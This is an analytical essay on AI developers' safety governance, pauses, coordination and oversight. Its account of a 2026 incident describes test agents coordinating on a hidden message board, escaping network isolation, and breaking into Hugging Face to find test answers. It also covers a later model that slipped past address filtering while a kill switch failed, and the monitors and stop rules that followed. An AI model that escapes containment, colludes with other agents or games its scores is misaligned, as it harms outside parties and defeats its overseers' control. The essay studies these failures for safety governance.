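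A promise that depends on rivals also requires someone to find out what the rivals are doing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that companies seldom act on the kind of ambiguous evidence this involves. He therefore disputes that it is easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to an immediate one. Anthropic's appendix requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about other developers, and the company admits that it will often not have enough information.

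Competition makes this evidence harder to get. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Removing it is a sensible precaution when developers are competing, but it leaves competitors with less evidence on which to base their own restraint.

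### Slowing down together

Companies that don't want to slow down alone could try to do it together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back work between countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control how fast automated AI development goes.

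The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably made the statement easier to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. In November Pachocki proposed common limits that each company could adopt on its own. A company would not let its models exceed a limit until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough.

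Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect a limit on loss alone and still make its models more capable.

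In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) disagrees with people who think a company should stop without waiting for an agreement. He prefers a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and use the time for safety research. A company that has already dropped out has no lead to use in this way. Irving replies that a company can pause for a limited period, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose much less than by dropping out, and everyone would get some evidence of how rivals respond. Alexander's objection is stronger when the company's lead is so short that even a brief pause would use it up.

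An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, because such agreements usually raise prices. Some of the largest AI companies have called for an exemption.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure the talks until Washington leads. Without an exemption, companies would probably find it easier to defend sharing information about accidents and safeguards than agreeing to delay their products.

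Companies can profit from slowing down together, so the suspicion is understandable. In the two-firm illustration, each firm's chance of winning safely rises from 33% to 45% if both keep to the agreement. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that calls for industry-wide rules may not be purely public-spirited, since common limits relieve a firm of the pressure to keep up with its rivals. Paul O'Neill's campaign to limit aluminium production made Alcoa a great deal of money without making aluminium any safer. The danger can be real even when firms have a commercial interest in a slowdown, but that interest means outsiders need some way to check that the companies use the time they gain for safety.

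A government rule could require every domestic developer to meet the same standard, without the companies having to trust one another or make a private agreement. A common objection to regulating American companies first is that the rule would not bind developers abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. The more Chinese developers rely on American work, the more they would slow, and the longer an American slowdown could last before the United States lost its lead.

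## What AI developers have done when safety and commercial goals met

Until the United States has a rule of that kind, AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to hold a model back. Their decisions since 2023 give some idea of how they weigh safety against commercial goals. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies' own statements or from people who left unhappy.

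### Who can overrule the managers

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's business through a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company had reduced a risk. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

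Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. The trust therefore influences releases mainly through the directors it chooses. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but executives at its owner, Google, can overrule them. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

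None of these bodies appears to have publicly blocked a release that managers wanted. This is weak evidence about their influence, because a committee could delay a model privately, and managers may not propose releases they expect the committee to refuse.

A board's legal authority can also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Although the dispute did not concern a particular release, it fits Cyert and March's view of a firm as a coalition, because the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but employees and investors could make doing so ruinous for the company.

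### Promises of computing power and time

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

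The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 by 2027, a team with 20 units would have only 2% of the total. A developer that grows this fast can fully keep such a promise while safety's share of its resources shrinks. OpenAI seems not to have kept even this limited promise.

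Testing time may have shrunk too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester said it took two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can save time without reducing the number of tests, but it helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

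Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, who had led its policy research, thought the burden of proof was shifting. Fortune (2025) reported his criticism that a company post about safety tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. NASA's managers had asked for that kind of evidence before Challenger's launch. But Brundage was criticising how the company described its approach, and a blog post is weak evidence of how it decides on releases.

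In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists the head of ethics, the chief futurist, and a former leader of safety teams as other recent departures. People leave jobs for many reasons, so we cannot tell from a list of departures how many left because of a dispute over safety.

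The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The newspaper said OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate groups handle separate dangers. The accounts differ mainly on whether a team still considers those dangers together.

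We cannot tell from the organisation chart whether these changes made OpenAI less careful. Pagell and colleagues found that safety and production were most compatible in factories that managed them jointly, which is a point in favour of the merger. Boeing's experience is a reason for concern, because the people checking a design there feared the managers who wanted it finished. The most important factor is whether the combined executive's success depends on how soon models are ready.

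### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models, running as many separate agents, found ways onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot".

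OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The table is based on that post and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
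| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to the test and found that agents were using the message board | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained full control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

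If OpenAI's account is right, this is a clear example of structural secrecy. By 27 June, its employees collectively had most of the facts they needed, but the people deciding in July whether to resume did not have all of those facts. Like Boeing's chief project engineer, OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. But it also published the advice of 27 June, which makes the company look worse.

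OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying what the agents did, and the older version might have missed some of it.

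Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". He also asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that he thought the first announcement was mainly publicity. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after disclosing its role. The report's detail weakens Hutchins's criticism, though a company seeking publicity could still publish an honest report.

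### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that experts estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, but said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

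OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which its own framework required safeguards during development. The pause is therefore some evidence that a written commitment can affect what a developer does when keeping it is expensive. But OpenAI faced both the commitment and the break-in within a few weeks, so we cannot separate their effects.

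The pause seems to have cost OpenAI more in research than in sales. Work on its products continued, and it released Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. By then it had confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and had required stronger safeguards for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. (Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend.)

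Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which a fixed delay does not guarantee. Two weeks could be too long or much too short.

On 20 September, another research model got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until 1 October.

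OpenAI's second pause was in some ways broader than its first, even though reaching a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into another company's servers. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, near misses usually reassured people. OpenAI's managers may have reacted differently because they had already seen from the July break-in how such an escape could end. The later escape also exposed a weakness in the controls, so it was hard to see as a success.

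In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and look for gaps. In November, it described controls for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A training job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

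### Why Anthropic did not pause

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, and let them use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear gain in finding them. The restriction limited sales but also advertised the model's capability. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed general sales of this kind of model by about two months, which is evidence of a real but modest commercial sacrifice.

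Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. Axios reported that they did not technically escape, because the company had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by 9 September. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

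In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, arguing that they prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The companies' different decisions do not show which of them cares more about safety, just as UPS's decision to retire its MD-11s did not prove it more careful than FedEx. OpenAI's agents had got through barriers that were supposed to hold, while Anthropic's had used a connection that should not have been there. A company can fix the second problem faster because it only has to correct a setting, not rebuild a test environment. But Anthropic had promised in February to do less if rivals were close behind, and it judged its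 own safeguards in August. An outsider would need to know how well those safeguards worked to tell whether its decision was sound or just convenient.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

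### Fear for the company and memory of the accident

Gaba and Greve's theory could explain OpenAI's pauses if its managers feared that another escape might destroy the company. Losing staff was one possible threat to its survival. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. This is plausible because a developer depends heavily on a few people whom its rivals would gladly hire, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

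But a company whose test environment leaks also has a technical reason to stop using it. So although OpenAI's pauses resemble the airlines' response to accidents, fear for survival may not have caused them. To test whether it did, researchers would need to compare several developers that had similar incidents but different finances.

We also can't tell yet whether OpenAI's attention to safety will fade. At the coal mines Madsen studied, the safety gains after an accident took about five years to disappear, and the Hugging Face break-in happened less than five months ago. The Superalignment team lost its resources within a year, but OpenAI hadn't created it in response to an accident. That loss looks more like the result of competition for scarce chips than of people forgetting a disaster.

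Whether OpenAI keeps paying the 20% monitoring cost will be a useful test of whether its attention to safety lasts. Like the airline's extra inspection day, monitoring is a constant expense and will usually find nothing. If OpenAI still monitors every comparable run in 2029, after three uneventful years, that will be good evidence. Outsiders would have to know what share of runs it monitors, because the cost could also fall if the technology became cheaper.

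### Getting used to misbehaving models

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are normalising deviance through four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safe. Information about danger fails to reach the people who make decisions. Outside oversight is weak because developers write their own safety policies, run many of their own tests, and hold most of the expertise needed to check them.

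The record supports parts of this. Rivals compete hard, safety researchers have left in protest, and developers largely set their own rules. The break-in is more specific evidence of structural secrecy than the departures are, because OpenAI has published who noticed what and when.

There is less evidence of normalisation itself. The closest is the advice of 27 June. OpenAI says that models have long found unintended ways to earn rewards, usually through simple shortcuts, so the on-call staff may have seen agents looking for a way around a test as routine. Or they may not have understood what they had found. Less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the break-in, whereas O-ring erosion at NASA went on for years. Knowing the staff's reasons, and how many similar alerts had proved harmless, would help to decide between these explanations.

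Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and write that "consistency is not proof". The same departures and policy changes could come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that people in AI are much more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

One proposed test for telling learning from the normalisation of danger is to look at when a company changes its safety policies. A company that is learning should change them when new safety information appears, while one that is normalising danger should loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the break-in and the findings about Astra, which looks like learning, but its earlier provision for relaxing safeguards depends on what rivals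 release. Anthropic cited both safety information and competition when it dropped its pause commitment.

The test will be difficult to apply because so much happens in this industry. If a rival releases an important model every six weeks and a safety incident becomes public every two months, almost any policy change will closely follow both. Researchers would have to study which clauses changed and in which direction, preferably without knowing when they changed. Barkett and colleagues also suggest analysing what former employees have said, but people who resign in protest are more likely than their colleagues to think standards have slipped. Interviews with those who stayed would make the evidence more balanced.

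### The system around the model

In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues applied systems safety to AI. This branch of engineering treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and incentives. The field's central claim is that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Kroll and colleagues criticise developers for testing a model as though it were a single component.

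The break-in illustrates their point about components. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out during a test. A developer that examined one agent would call it 99.9% reliable. If 1,000 agents work independently, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one finds a way out. If they share a message board, all of them can use what one discovers.

Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations anticipate fewer failures than their systems can produce. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous, but it had not expected agents working on separate tasks to cooperate.

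They reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, especially hypothetical future systems, because they think such questions draw attention away from how real systems fail. The break-in is hard to reconcile with that position. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, so any explanation must include the models' behaviour. But that behaviour depended heavily on the system around the models. OpenAI found that giving the model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure. A good investigation therefore needs to cover both the model and the organisation.

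Like Barkett and colleagues, Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons mostly from organisations that failed, including the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. They say the preconditions of disaster are common in information technology and that workers there will recognise them. A survey could test this if it included firms that have avoided disaster.

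### Scores, pay and the power to stop

Little is publicly known about how AI developers reward their managers for safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether pay has distorted decisions, as it may have done at Texas City. Staff at these companies commonly hold shares or options, which give them a reason to want growth but also a reason to avoid a scandal that would ruin the company. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare bonus plans and promotion decisions with what managers did when test results were bad.

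The clearest example of measurement going wrong involves the models. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. The agents had learned to earn a score and had little reason to give up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's plant manager neglects maintenance for a similar reason. OpenAI's remedy is similar too, as it is adding rewards for how a model does a task, including for stopping safely when the task is impossible. This is only an analogy, not evidence about whether OpenAI's executives chase the wrong measures.

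The evidence about authority to stop the work is better. Before the break-in, the on-call staff investigated a real warning and let the test continue. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger's launch.

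OpenAI has also built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the system itself breaks down, a sensible response to the kill switch that failed. Reaching that decision can take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, and responders then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous model could run for about an hour in that time, which makes the automatic stop for internet access valuable. An hour would still have been a great improvement in June, when two weeks passed between the alert and the break-in.

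We do not know how responders will use these powers when pausing a run is inconvenient. If nine in ten alerts are false, and each one interrupts an expensive run, responders may come under pressure to dismiss them quickly. OpenAI could publish how many alerts it receives, how often responders pause a run, and how many pauses prove unnecessary. A record with no unnecessary pauses would be worrying, because it would suggest that responders pause only when they are certain.

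In November, OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They could notice warnings that staff have come to treat as routine. But OpenAI invited them, and being able to examine a safeguard is not the same as being able to stop a release. The FAA has both powers over Boeing, although it did not always use them well.

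### Where the comparison with airlines fails

A crash kills an airline's own passengers and frightens its customers, so the airline has strong reasons to prevent the next one. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products. In a much larger disaster, everyone might suffer, including the staff and customers of developers that had been careful. Both cases weaken the link between a developer's caution and its survival. Gaba and Greve thought such a link made struggling airlines respond to accidents.

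People who use a chatbot cannot see how well its developer isolates the models it is still testing, whereas airline passengers can at least see which aircraft model they are booked on. OpenAI's break-in happened during an internal test of a model it never planned to sell. A customer who wanted to choose the safest developer could not have known about the warnings in May and June.

The accident record for AI is short, and the technology changes too quickly for old data to help much. Rose could study the same kind of operation for three decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one can have abilities that nobody has observed before. A year without an incident therefore provides little evidence about the next year. OpenAI says it wants structured safety documents, modelled on the safety cases used in other dangerous industries, before it continues any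 major reinforcement learning run. It expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

AI developers also fund precautions differently. A struggling airline has to pay for them out of its own revenue, while leading AI developers have been able to raise large sums from investors. This gives them financial slack, which helped protect workers in the firms that Wiengarten and colleagues studied. But investors supply the money because they expect rapid growth, and more money can't make up for a month lost to a rival. AI developers may therefore resemble the metal mines, which could best afford repairs when prices were high but also lost the most by stopping work then.

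OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to sell shares to the public, which would add pressure to meet quarterly earnings forecasts. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met such forecasts. A listing would also require the companies to tell investors more about their risks, but the United States has no inspectors for AI developers as it has for coal mines. Axios reported in August that the federal review of new models was voluntary and that its details were not public.

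AI developers have an advantage over airlines because they can keep nearly complete records of what a model did and wrote, then run a new monitor on old records to see what it would have caught. NASA had no comparable way to repeat Challenger's last flight with better sensors. If developers preserved the records of near misses and let outside researchers study them, they could learn about dangerous behaviour without waiting for an accident. This would also mean revealing information that might help competitors, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far accepted only in part.
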